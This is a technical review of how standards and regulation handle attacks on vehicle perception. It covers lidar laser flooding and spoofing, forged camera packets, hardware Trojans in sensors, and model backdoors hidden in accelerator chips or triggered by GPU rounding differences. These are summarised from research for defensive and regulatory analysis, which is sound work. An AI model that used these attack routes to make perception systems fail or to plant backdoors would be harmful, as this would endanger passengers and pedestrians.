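| More: it detects too many | A reflection produces a second object | Spoofed echoes produce a false object |
| Intermittent: detection comes and goes | A pedestrian is at the edge of the lidar's range | Spoofing succeeds in only some scans |
| Erroneous but credible: the information is wrong but believable | Poor calibration shifts distances slightly | Radio interference shifts distances slightly |

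The phrase "erroneous but credible" is especially useful because it leads engineers to look for errors that would not trigger a fault alarm. They must also consider each component's known limitations and the conditions in which its performance may deteriorate. Researchers have published attacks on several commercial lidars, so a careful engineer would treat strong laser light as a known condition.

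But the examples suggest natural causes and faults. In one, low, bright sunlight prevents a shuttle's cameras from measuring the distance to the footpath. In another, a shuttle loses its long-range sensors and continues at low speed with its short-range ones. An engineer working from these examples would probably prepare for glare and broken parts.

The second example would also be a good response to a lidar attack, provided that the shuttle detected the attack. If the short-range sensors reached 3 metres and the shuttle braked at 2 m/s², its highest safe speed would be:

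√(2 × 2 × 3) = 3.5 m/s

That is about 12 km/h, with no allowance for reaction time. The passengers would reach their stop, and the attacker would only delay them.

SACE therefore does not fully make up for the narrow boundary of AMLAS. A maker can analyse sensor attacks within SACE's steps, but one that considers only sunlight and faults could appear to have followed the same steps. Conventional analysis may also work poorly for sensor attacks. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, argue that established safety methods are not well suited to machine learning and complex sensing, and propose an adaptation.

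Another option is to assess safety and security together from the start. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023) recommends a joint framework for low-speed automated vehicles, which would include the shuttle. The University of York and the transport research company TRL helped write it. It is not British government policy and, according to a disclaimer, its content does not necessarily represent the Department for Transport's position.

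### Standards for cars, aircraft and other industries

AMLAS and SACE were developed at a university. Standards bodies and the European aviation regulator are producing their own documents on machine learning, which may eventually matter more to manufacturers.

| Document | Field | Status | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Published in December 2024 | Voluntary, and lasts until the end of 2030 at most |
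| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | All industries | Published in January 2024 | Information only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | All industries | Still in preparation in 2025 | Could set requirements for those who adopt it |
| EASA concept paper | Aviation | Second issue published in March 2024 | Guidance |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Aviation | Published for comment in November 2025 | None until EASA adopts it |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Aviation | Still in preparation in 2025 | Authorities could accept it as a way to comply |

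ISO/PAS 8800 is the most relevant to the shuttle. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) described the draft as guidance on safety-related machine learning in road vehicles and linked its scope to the use of assurance cases. Paterson and colleagues list the draft among the guidance that AMLAS has supported. A maker that follows ISO/PAS 8800 may therefore produce an argument similar to the outline above.

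Its published scope covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs from AI elements, systematic errors and random hardware errors. A model that misreads a sign with stickers on it produces an insufficient output, so scene attacks fit fairly well. A flooded lidar fits less well, because the model's output is wrong only as a result of false input. The maker could argue that the AI element worked correctly and that the problem belongs under ISO/SAE 21434, where a low feasibility rating could again leave the lidar unprotected.

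ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety functions of all kinds, including those in industrial machines. It discusses resilience to malicious inputs, but as a Technical Report it sets no requirements. Its planned successor, TS 22440, is a Technical Specification and could require manufacturers to justify their trust in sensor data. That depends on whether the drafters turn the report's discussion of malicious inputs into a requirement and whether they include attacks on the sensor as well as on the model.

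In aviation, EASA's concept paper first covered applications that assist a human (Level 1). *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes it as EASA's first usable guidance for safety-related machine learning at that level. The second issue added Level 2, in which people and AI work as a team. A pilot can sometimes notice that a camera-based landing aid is wrong, for example by looking out of the window. A drone that flies itself has no pilot to make that check, and neither issue covers that degree of autonomy.

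Under the concept paper, applicants should also identify security risks that affect safety, including threats specific to machine learning. This is broader than a safety case that leaves out attackers, but its effect depends on what counts as a security risk. An assessment that uses the process in AMC 20-42 probably leaves out jamming, and it is unclear whether it includes a laser aimed at a camera.

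The same problem could affect ARP6983/ED-324, the joint standard from SAE and EUROCAE. An earlier industry paper, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), suggests where the standard's boundary might lie. It examines obstacles to certifying machine learning in aircraft, trains and cars. Airbus, Thales and Renault took part, and some contributors also belonged to the EUROCAE working group responsible for ED-324. The paper concentrates on machine-learning subsystems and states that "Cybersecurity is not addressed."

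That was a reasonable limit for a research paper, and it does not bind the drafters of the standard. If they adopted the same limit, security would still be left to DO-326A and ED-202A. An aircraft maker could then assure its model under one standard and its networks under another, and neither would require it to show that the aircraft's cameras and receivers can withstand jamming.

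## What standards for AI security say about inputs

Methods for assuring a machine-learning model usually start at its input and assume that the sensor data are sound. Standards for AI security also focus on the input, because feeding a model carefully designed data is one of the best-known ways to make it fail. Security standards could therefore cover attacks that the safety standards leave out.

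But most of these standards describe an attacker who makes a small or carefully designed change to data. That fits stickers on a road sign better than a laser that floods a lidar. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the only one with the force of law, and it does not apply directly to cars or aircraft.

### Which products the AI Act covers

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and places extra requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. Many of these systems are safety components of products that other EU laws already regulate. Annex I lists those laws in two sections. Article 15 applies directly to products under Section A laws, such as medical devices and toys. Section B contains laws with their own approval systems, including those for motor vehicles and civil aviation. When the European Commission adopts new AI rules under a Section B law, it only has to take the Act's high-risk requirements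 into account. An authority that approves the hospital shuttle would therefore check its cybersecurity against UN Regulation 155, not Article 15.

In July 2026, the EU moved machinery from Section A to Section B through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety organisation, reports that the official reasons were the "specific nature of machinery" and the need for simpler rules. According to the law firm Cooley, most of the Act's high-risk provisions no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must instead add relevant health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The maker of an automated forklift would have had to meet Article 15, but must now meet those new requirements, which may or may not mention attacks on a model's input.

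Article 15 still applies directly to some critical infrastructure. One example would be a traffic-light controller on the road outside the hospital that uses a lidar to keep cars at red until everyone has crossed. The July regulation limits safety functions to those intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the controller has one. A similar system intended only to shorten queues might not be high-risk, as long as its failure could not endanger anyone.

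The regulation also postponed the high-risk requirements:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU's reasons included delays in writing the supporting standards and in setting up national systems for checking compliance. According to Cooley, a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements, unless it changes the design significantly. A traffic-light controller with a poorly protected lidar could therefore go on sale in November 2027 and stay on sale for years.

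### What Article 15 requires

Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how a system is used, what it outputs or how well it performs. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article calls adversarial examples or model evasion. It lists these alongside attacks on training data and attempts to extract confidential information.

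The Act defines input data as data "provided to or directly acquired by" an AI system. A lidar scan is input data under this definition, so an attacker who adds false points to the scan has changed the input. If the attacker designs those points to exploit a weakness in the detection model, as researchers did against Apollo, the scan becomes an input designed to cause a mistake.

Flooding the lidar with laser pulses is harder to classify, because a model that misses a pedestrian who is absent from its data has arguably made no mistake. The general requirement in paragraph 5 fits better because it concerns the outputs of the whole system. The attacker has exploited a weakness in the lidar to make the controller turn the lights green for cars.

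The answer then depends on whether the lidar is part of the AI system. A company that sells the lidar and the controller as one product would have difficulty denying that it is. A company that supplies only the software could argue that the weakness is in someone else's equipment. According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 15. Those guidelines could settle the question.

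Paragraph 4, on robustness, contains the most useful remedies for a flooded lidar. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and suggests redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. For the controller, this could mean a second sensor of a different type, or a rule that keeps the cars' light red whenever the lidar data look wrong. The paragraph does not mention attackers, although it does mention errors that arise from interaction with people.

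Article 15 requires countermeasures against some attacks on inputs, but it specifies no attack signal and no criterion for passing a test. Paragraph 2 of the article requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, but it does not mention cybersecurity.

### The draft European standard

The details are supposed to come from a harmonised standard. Any provider (the Act's term for a company that puts an AI system on the market) that follows the standard would have a presumption of conformity.

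The standard for paragraph 5 is prEN 18282. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released the draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), for comment in May 2026. Its forecast publication date is 12 January 2027, almost 11 months before the first high-risk requirements apply. The presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. It would still not cover the robustness requirement in paragraph 4, because the draft supports only paragraph 5.

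CEN-CENELEC define an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that makes the system behave very differently. They give the example of artificial noise that misleads image recognition. A lidar scan flooded with noise does not fit this definition, because the change is not small.

The draft's definition of model evasion has no size limit. It covers any attack that can alter an AI system's correct behaviour on specific inputs or classes of inputs. The draft also counts sensor data as data that a model receives in operation. An assessor could therefore classify the flood as model evasion, though the provider could reply that the flood attacks the lidar, not the model.

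A second difficulty is that the draft covers only "AI-specific" cybersecurity and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. A laser can defeat a lidar system that contains no machine learning. In the Autoware collision with an inflatable car, for example, the software detected obstacles with a geometric method. The provider could therefore argue that the weakness is not specific to AI. Conventional cybersecurity standards deal mainly with computers and networks, so laser attacks could fall outside both kinds of standard.

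The draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting and responding to adversarial attacks, and on testing for them. The testing clauses cover the choice of relevant attacks, the attacker's assumed knowledge of the system and the acceptance criteria. These clauses could place strong demands on providers, but their wording is in the paid part of the document. An annex lists AI-specific assets and is normative, meaning that it forms part of the requirements. If it includes sensors, a provider will have trouble ignoring attacks on them.

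The draft may still include little about any particular sensor. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's page on the project, describes the draft as not specific to any sector, so the same text has to work for a traffic-light controller and for software that ranks job applicants. That is a sensible reason to leave lidar out, provided the standards for each sector cover it.

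### Why protection against small changes does not carry over

Much of the research on adversarial examples uses a precise version of the "small perturbation" idea. The attacker starts with an ordinary input x and adds a change δ. No element of δ may be larger than a limit ε:

x′ = x + δ, where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Each element of a camera image is a pixel value, often on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A model has certified robustness if formal verification has proved that its answer stays the same for every permitted change to the input.

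For example, suppose a lidar detector reports a pedestrian if at least 25 points lie between 29.5 and 30.5 metres away. A pedestrian 30 metres away produces 50 points, measured at between 29.7 and 30.3 metres. If an attacker shifts each distance by up to 0.2 metres, all 50 points still lie between 29.5 and 30.5 metres, so the detector is certified for ε = 0.2 metres. That is enough to withstand the radio interference that shifted distances by up to 0.1 metres.

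Now suppose a flood of laser pulses replaces 48 of the 50 points with random distances between 0 and 100 metres. This is 96%, the share of points that one commercial lidar lost in the stationary tests described earlier. Each random point has a 1% chance of landing in the detector's one-metre range, so the expected number of points there is:

2 + 48 × 0.01 ≈ 2.5

The detector needs 25, so it misses the pedestrian. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover this case, because a point that jumps from 30 to 70 metres has moved 200 times the allowed distance.

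Proving robustness for a larger ε would not solve the problem. Suppose a bright light turns every pixel of a camera image white, and the original images contain no pixel darker than 0.1. An image of a pedestrian and an image of an empty crossing are then both within 0.9 of the all-white image. A model certified for ε = 0.9 on both originals would have to give the white image the same answer as each of them, so it could not distinguish the pedestrian from the empty crossing.

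A limit on how many points an attacker can change would describe some sensor attacks better. The lidar detector still finds the pedestrian if an attacker removes any 25 of the 50 points. With its threshold lowered from 25 points to 2, it would also find the pedestrian during the flood, since two genuine points remain. But the flood would put at least two random points in about 8% of the empty one-metre ranges in the same direction, so the detector would report pedestrians who were not there.

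For the traffic-light controller, recognising the flood and keeping the cars at red would be more useful. This protects people without requiring the model to find a pedestrian in data that no longer contain one. Certified robustness is still useful against small changes, including digital ones made between the sensor and the model.

The evidence available to a provider also comes mainly from ordinary image recognition. Of the 115 papers on defences that Lopez Pellicer and colleagues surveyed, 82 concern computer vision in general and 33 concern autonomous systems. Their survey deliberately concentrates on vision, so these figures do not measure research on lidar. They warn that tests using only static images or digital changes rarely expose weaknesses that arise when perception, planning and control interact.

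### Broader wording from ETSI

ETSI, the third of Europe's official standards bodies, has already published a standard with broader wording, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to do the same and withdraw any conflicting standards.

Under one provision, developers and operators "shall" ensure that AI systems withstand "adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". The definition of an adversarial attack refers to specially crafted inputs and sets no limit on their size. A flooded lidar scan is an unexpected input even if the attacker knows nothing about the model. On a plain reading, the provision therefore requires protection against the main attacks on sensors as well as on models.

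The table compares how three of these texts would apply to different attacks. The entries, except those for the small digital change, are interpretations of the wording, and an assessor might disagree with them.

| Attack | AI Act, Article 15(5) | prEN 18282, "adversarial example" | EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digital change to an image | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Stickers on a road sign | Covered | Probably covered | Covered |
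| False lidar points designed to fool a model | Probably covered | Unclear | Covered |
| Flood of laser pulses at a lidar | Covered if the lidar is part of the AI system | Probably not covered | Covered as an unexpected input |
| Bright light that blinds a camera | Covered if the camera is part of the AI system | Probably not covered | Covered as an unexpected input |

EN 304 223 gives "withstand" no measurable meaning, which weakens the standard. Developers and operators must analyse threats, but operators can consider cost and their company's tolerance for risk when choosing protections. ETSI recommends that the analysis address AI-specific attacks and gives three examples: data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. The first corrupts training data, and the other two reveal information about it. These examples would give an engineer no particular reason to consider attacks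 on sensors, such as those that use lasers.

Two other ETSI provisions could help against attacks on sensors. Developers must check data and inputs for errors and malicious content when they design a model. This could include a plausibility check on lidar scans. They must also assess external components, such as a lidar from another company, but only for AI-specific risks. A security assessment before release must include testing, but ETSI does not say which attacks to test.

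EN 304 223 is voluntary. It also does not give providers the AI Act's presumption of conformity, because the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the supporting standards. A city that buys traffic-light controllers could still require compliance with the standard in a contract.

### Guidance from ISO/IEC and NIST

The newest international document is ISO/IEC 27090, published on 14 October 2026 after about four years of work. Its stated aim is to provide information about security threats specific to AI systems and how to detect and mitigate them (ISO/IEC, 2026). It is therefore guidance, although it is formally a full International Standard.

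*ISO/IEC 27090*, a summary of the standard by the company IsecT, reports that the standard covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page on each. The summary describes evasion as misleading an algorithm with "carefully-crafted training or prompt inputs". A prompt is usually text typed into a chatbot, so this description does not clearly cover a laser pulse aimed at a sensor. The standard's own definition may be broader.

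The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used classification of attacks, NIST AI 100-2. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), includes evasion, poisoning and attacks on privacy among its main categories. Under evasion, it discusses physical attacks such as stickers on road signs, which are scene attacks.

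NIST describes the document as voluntary guidance, but it may still influence other standards. Vassilev and colleagues intend it to give those standards a common language. ETSI, for example, lists the 2023 edition as a reference for its principle on evaluating threats. If standards writers adopt a vocabulary centred on deceiving models, they may overlook attacks that blind the camera instead.

### Catalogues that include physical attacks

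MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, comes closer to covering attacks on sensors. It is run by MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, and is unrelated to the lidar benchmark of the same name. The catalogue includes access to the physical environment as one way to reach a model. An attacker with this access can influence data as the system collects it, without breaking into a computer. This covers both putting a sticker on a sign and aiming a laser at a lidar.

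Auto-ISAC, through which car makers and suppliers share security information, publishes the Automotive Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on vehicles that includes attacks on their sensors. An engineer assessing the shuttle would find it more useful than a general list of attacks on AI. Neither catalogue sets requirements or specifies tests.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre published a report on self-driving cars in 2021. Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, explain how cars use cameras and lidar, but their main examples of attacks are paint on the road and stickers on a stop sign. They also demonstrated two attacks on a model that recognises traffic signs:

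- Small changes to the pixels of an image made the model report more than 100 signs where there were two.
- A pattern resembling stickers made it read a "keep right" sign as "priority road".

The first attack requires access to the digital image, and the second imitates a scene attack. Neither disturbs the camera, so they show weaknesses in the model but not the effects of attacking the sensor itself.

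Dede and colleagues recommend checking models and data throughout a system's life, including against deliberately altered inputs. They also want car makers to prepare for incidents, because wider use of automated driving could lead to real attacks, while those known so far came from theory and controlled experiments. Their report states that it does not represent Commission policy.

The force of these documents in December 2026 is as follows:

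| Document | Status | Force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | In force, but its requirements apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Binding, but not directly on vehicles, aircraft or machinery |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | None yet, but could give a presumption of conformity |
| EN 304 223 | Published in December 2025 | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published in October 2026 | Guidance |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Current edition published in March 2025 | Voluntary guidance |
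| MITRE ATLAS and the Automotive Threat Matrix | Available to use | None of their own |
| ENISA and Joint Research Centre report | Published in 2021 | Recommendations only |

ETSI EN 304 223 lists the mitigations in the MITRE ATLAS catalogue as a reference for 5 of its 13 principles, including the one on evaluating threats but not the one on testing. A developer who follows the reference might learn that attackers can reach a model through its physical surroundings, but the standard does not require developers to use any of the references it lists.

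## Authenticated data and trusted parts

In many products, the processor cannot verify that an image came from the camera's sensor chip. The cable between them usually carries data over CSI-2, which in its standard form neither encrypts nor authenticates images, as Jang explains in *Signing Right Away* (2025). Adapters sold to the public can turn any video into a valid CSI-2 signal, so someone with access to the cable could replace the camera's view with a recording.

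An industry specification can now protect this link well, but the protection starts inside the sensor chip, once the measurement is digital. A laser or a malicious analogue circuit acts before that point, so the false data arrive with valid authentication tags. European policy on malicious parts focuses on who supplies them and does not specify a test for hidden analogue circuits.

### Forged images inside the vehicle

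An attacker does not need to touch the cable if the camera shares a network with other computers. Peri and Wool assumed that the attacker had already hacked one of those computers in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024). They used a Kia Niro with an experimental driver-assistance system, whose camera sent each picture in 263 packets of about 4.6 rows each. Their tool sent forged packets just ahead of the genuine ones, replacing less than 10% of the picture with a strip that showed a stop sign. An object detector recognised the sign, but it stood in for the car's driving software, so the experiment did not show a car stopping.

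Peri and Wool also tested a defence that needs no cryptography. The processor tells the camera to change the width of each picture by a few pixels at random. The pixels travel row after row in one stream, so if the rows in the attacker's strip are two pixels too short, each row starts two pixels further out of place than the row above. After 100 rows, the error is 200 pixels, and the detector no longer recognises the sign. The best attack against this defence succeeded 0.2% of the time and showed a stop sign for 0.2 seconds, whereas a vehicle takes about 2.5 seconds to stop. However, the defence fails if the attacker can read the commands that set the width.

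### How the sensor and processor authenticate each other

The MIPI Alliance, the industry body behind CSI-2, has developed a more direct solution. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* describes four specifications that add security to the connection. Despite the name, they also apply to lidars and radars that use CSI-2. In the hospital shuttle, the framework would work roughly as follows:

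1. **Authentication.** When the shuttle starts, the processor checks that the camera holds a credential it trusts. The camera can check the processor in the same way. The credential is either a certificate or a key that both parts received in advance.
2. **Session keys.** The two parts set up a secure session with secret keys.
3. **Tagging.** The camera uses a session key to attach an authentication tag to its image data, and the processor checks the tag.
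4. **Commands.** The camera and processor can protect commands, such as exposure settings, with tags of their own.

The first two steps use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), which another industry group designed for computer equipment. It adds little delay. Alves, Albertini and Simplicio (2023), in *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication*, measured a start-up time of tens of milliseconds on simulated devices, not cameras. According to MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security*, an update scheduled for 2026 halves the number of exchanges needed before secure video can start, and the specification for commands dates from December 2025.

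A camera's data may pass through several bridge chips on the way to the processor. The MIPI framework's protection is "end-to-end", meaning that the sensor chip attaches the tag, the processor chip checks it, and a bridge without the session key cannot replace it. MIPI Alliance's *Introducing the MIPI Security Framework* contrasts this with MACsec, a network standard that protects each stretch of the link separately. With MACsec, a compromised bridge could check the tag on an incoming image, alter the image and attach a new, valid tag. Hawkes and Wietfeldt, who co-chair MIPI's security group, recommend in *Camera Security Framework Addresses Regulatory Requirements* (2024) that the processor authenticate the bridges as well.

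### Full, partial or no protection

Tagging every pixel takes a lot of computation. The camera in the Kia produces 1936 × 1216 pixels of one byte each, or about 2.35 million bytes per picture. AES, the cipher used to compute the tags, works on blocks of 16 bytes, so a tag for the whole picture covers about 147,000 blocks. At 30 pictures a second, AES has to process 4.4 million blocks a second.

The framework offers two sets of algorithms. The "efficiency" set provides tags without encryption and suits sensors that typically send less than 2 gigabits a second. The Kia's camera would send about 0.57 gigabits a second at 30 pictures a second. The "performance" set adds optional encryption for faster sensors with dedicated hardware.

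Manufacturers can also choose to protect all of a picture, selected parts of it or none of it, and can change this setting from one picture to the next. In *New Camera Security Framework Addresses Security Requirements* (2025), Hawkes and Wietfeldt justify partial protection as a way to limit network traffic, power consumption and heat.

Partial protection could leave room for the stop-sign attack, which altered less than a tenth of the picture. If the shuttle's camera always left the same tenth untagged, an attacker could put the sign there. A better scheme would tag a different half of each picture, chosen so that the attacker could not predict it. If a forged strip then had a 50% chance of escaping the tagged half each time, its chance of escaping in ten successive pictures would be:

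0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

Ten pictures take a third of a second, so the processor would almost certainly detect the attack before the shuttle stopped.

Knowing that a product uses the framework is therefore not enough, because the lowest setting applies no integrity protection. A buyer also needs to know which data the sensor tags and what the processor does when a tag is wrong. If the processor just discards the image, an attacker who corrupts the data can still blind the shuttle, which would have to slow down or stop.

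### Which attacks pass with valid tags

The table assumes that the shuttle's maker has protected the whole picture and the commands.

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Replacing the camera with an unauthorised one | Authentication fails |
| Feeding a recording into the cable | The tags are missing or wrong |
| Altering part of a picture on the link | The tag no longer matches |
| Replaying an old, genuine picture | A sequence number can reveal it |
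| Sending a false exposure command | The command has no valid tag |
| Using flickering light to put stripes in the picture | The tag is valid |
| Hiding a pedestrian with laser pulses | The tag is valid |
| Disturbing the sensor's analogue circuit with radio waves | The tag is valid |

In the last three rows, the data are already false when the sensor tags them. Jang describes a similar problem with photo-signing software, which can correctly sign a forgery because it cannot check where the pixels came from.

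MIPI's own explanations can obscure this limit. Hawkes and Wietfeldt derive their security requirements partly from UN Regulation 155, and they include its reference to manipulating the information a sensor collects. The regulation's example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor, but meeting all their requirements would not enable a system to detect it. MIPI also says that the framework helps driver-assistance systems reach ASIL D, the strictest safety level. That claim is reasonable for errors on the link, but a lidar scan full of false echoes can cross the link without error.

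The framework is voluntary, and only alliance members can read the specifications, but it has considerable industry support. MIPI Alliance lists Bosch, Mobileye, Nvidia and Sony among the companies that helped develop it. Chip makers can also buy ready-made designs. *Securing Camera Data* (Neustadter and Kalra, 2026) advertises one from the design company Synopsys.

### Malicious circuits inside sensors

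Authentication depends on the honesty of the sensor's maker and everyone else who handled it. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit that has no effect until a particular signal activates it. In *SenTrojan*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested hardware Trojans in the analogue circuits of 14 sensors. They activated the Trojans from outside with light, sound, ultrasound or radio waves, without access to any software.

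One of their two designs adds a small circuit that detects a signal of a certain strength or frequency. In a typical version, the signal has to last about four seconds, so a brief factory test is unlikely to activate the circuit. Once activated, the circuit can disable the sensor or hold its output at a false value until somebody resets it.

The other design changes an ordinary component, without adding a separate trigger circuit, so that the sensor becomes more vulnerable to interference. For example, a vibration that swings evenly between −1 and +1 averages zero, and a filter removes it. If a modified amplifier cuts off everything above +0.5, the average becomes about −0.11. The filter lets this constant error through, and the sensor reports a tilt that does not exist.

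The effects were much larger than those of the same kind of interference on unmodified sensors:

| Sensor | Unmodified | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | Ultrasound silenced it from 0.5 m | Ultrasound silenced it from 5.1 m |
| Temperature sensor | Errors from −2.2 to +5.6 °C | Errors from −11.6 to +27.1 °C |
| Accelerometer that measures tilt | No distortion | Error of up to 159° |
| Brake pressure sensor | Correct reading | Reading of zero |

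The only change to the temperature sensor was a longer wire. Across all 14 sensors, the trigger worked in 82–100% of 50 trials. Without the trigger, the modified sensors' readings stayed within about 3% of normal on average, and none of the Trojans activated by accident during the tests.

The evidence that such attacks can cause accidents is weaker. Wang and colleagues connected the brake pressure sensor to a simulated car, which failed to brake and hit an obstacle. They also simulated an aircraft that rolled and lost height after a false tilt reading. They did not modify a camera, lidar or radar. These sensors also contain amplifiers, filters and converters, so the same method could apply to them, but the experiments do not show how well it would work.

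The MIPI framework would not detect such a change, because the sensor would still have its genuine credential and produce valid tags. SPDM can also check a component's firmware, but these Trojans contain no firmware. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that their designs can evade conventional checks of digital integrity.

A manufacturer could also compare a sensor's electrical impedance with that of a trusted sample, which might reveal an added circuit but could miss a longer wire. It could test sensors with unusual sounds, lights and radio signals, although it could not try every trigger. A metal case would keep radio waves away from a pressure sensor, and an opaque one would block a laser. The shuttle's camera has to let in light, so its maker would need to rely more on comparing the camera with other sensors while the shuttle is running.

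### Backdoors that depend on the chip

The chip that runs the model can also be malicious. In *HAMLOCK* (2025), Amgain, Lobo and colleagues split a backdoor between a model and a custom accelerator, a chip designed to run neural networks. They altered the model so that up to three neurons responded with unusually high values to a trigger in the image, such as a small red square. The model itself still gave the correct answer. One hidden circuit in the accelerator monitored a few bits of those neurons' values, and when it detected the trigger, a second circuit changed the model's output scores.

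Changing a few bits is enough because computers store each of these scores as a number multiplied by a power of two. Suppose the model gives "stop sign" a score of 6 and "speed limit" a score of 1. Adding 3 to the exponent of the "speed limit" score multiplies that score by 2³, raising it to 8, above the score for "stop sign".

The attack succeeded every time on three sets of test images, including one of traffic signs. The hidden circuits could add as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power consumption. Anyone who tested the model on an ordinary computer would find nothing wrong, even if the test images contained the trigger.

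An attacker would need to change both the model and the chip's design, which limits the threat mainly to dishonest suppliers of custom chips. Amgain and colleagues argue that hardware tests would miss the circuits, but they did not run any. If the attack worked in a vehicle, a sticker could trigger it, so the attacker on the road would need only a scene attack.

A backdoor can also depend on a chip that nobody has tampered with. Different graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers in different orders and round the results slightly differently. In an example from *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026), one Nvidia GPU returned 0.99999994 and another 0.99999905 for a calculation whose exact answer is 1.

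Möller and colleagues exploited such differences by adjusting a model until it was almost undecided about a chosen image, then making small changes until rounding produced different answers on two GPUs. They tried this with three image-recognition models on five GPU configurations, using 100 target images for each pair. Average success rates were at least 94% for pairs whose results differed at all. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance.

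The backdoor is a limited threat to the shuttle because it affects only chosen images. It worked in more than half of attempts with up to four target images per model but became ineffective with more. The shuttle's camera is unlikely to record exactly the same picture twice, although the backdoors did survive some changes to the image. The more practical danger is to safety testing and accident investigation. An engineer who replays a suspicious image on an office computer may get the correct answer, even though the shuttle's computer gets it wrong.

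AMLAS, the assurance method from York, treats the model and its computing platform as one component, which is the right boundary for both attacks. The final tests should run on the chip the product will use. But these tests would find a backdoor only if they happened to include the trigger or the target image.

### What the rules require of parts

Two SAE International documents look relevant. SAE J3101, a recommended practice for road vehicles, concerns hardware security functions such as protected storage for cryptographic keys. Such storage would help keep a camera's credential secret but would not show whether somebody had altered the camera's amplifier. SAE AS5553, an aerospace standard, deals with counterfeit electronic parts. A sensor modified by its genuine manufacturer would not obviously count as counterfeit.

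The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has more legal force. It sets cybersecurity rules for products with digital elements and requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities for as long as they expect a product to be in use. Manufacturers must also exercise due diligence when they include other companies' components in a product. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies in full from 11 December 2027.

The Act excludes most of the products discussed here, however, including certified aviation products. It also excludes vehicles that fall under the EU's General Safety Regulation, because UN Regulation 155 already covers them, according to the NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026). The group, which brings together EU member states, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, says the Act does cover vehicle components sold separately, such as software, unless they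 are spare parts.

The maker of a lidar designed for cars could argue that the exclusion covers the lidar too, because the General Safety Regulation applies to components "intended for such vehicles". A company that sells a general-purpose lidar, for instance for a traffic-light controller, could not use that argument. It would have to handle vulnerabilities under the Act, but a software update cannot repair a maliciously altered amplifier, so the company would probably have to replace the sensor.

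The NIS Cooperation Group's risk assessment of connected and automated vehicles is dated 30 January 2026. The Commission published it on 13 February alongside a supply-chain toolbox. The European Commission's *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026) describes the toolbox as a common approach to identifying and reducing supply-chain risks. In the assessment, national experts identified 107 risks and rated 14 of them critical in impact and medium in likelihood, the highest combination any risk received.

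Sensors appear in three places among those 14 risks:

- **Hacking through sensors.** An attacker uses a sensor to reach other vehicle systems, or the reverse. These are network attacks.
- **Deceiving automated driving.** An attacker uses "adversarial techniques" to change how the vehicle drives. The supporting evidence includes the lidar tests at 60 km/h by Sato and colleagues.
- **Malicious suppliers.** A hostile country pressures a supplier, such as a sensor manufacturer, to put hidden hardware or software in its products.

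According to the assessment, existing measures against direct attacks on sensors are adequate as long as the sensors are sufficiently isolated from critical systems. It attributes the harm in many published experiments to errors in processing and decision-making. That explanation fits a model that misreads a sticker, but not a flooded lidar, because the lidar's data no longer contain the pedestrian. The assessment also relies on safety fallbacks under ISO 26262, which does not account for attackers.

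The group is much more critical of current measures against supplier risk, which it says are insufficient because type approval exists mainly to ensure traffic safety and a supplier may already have direct access to the vehicle. It considers deliberate sabotage unlikely but potentially devastating. It recommends that the Commission find proportionate ways to reduce dependence on high-risk suppliers, and that member states have the legal means to exclude them from critical supply chains.

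The recommendation to the Commission gives priority to decision-making systems, communication systems and vehicle controls that can receive remote updates. It does not list sensors. A Trojan like those in the *SenTrojan* experiments needs no remote update, because the attacker activates it with a physical signal.

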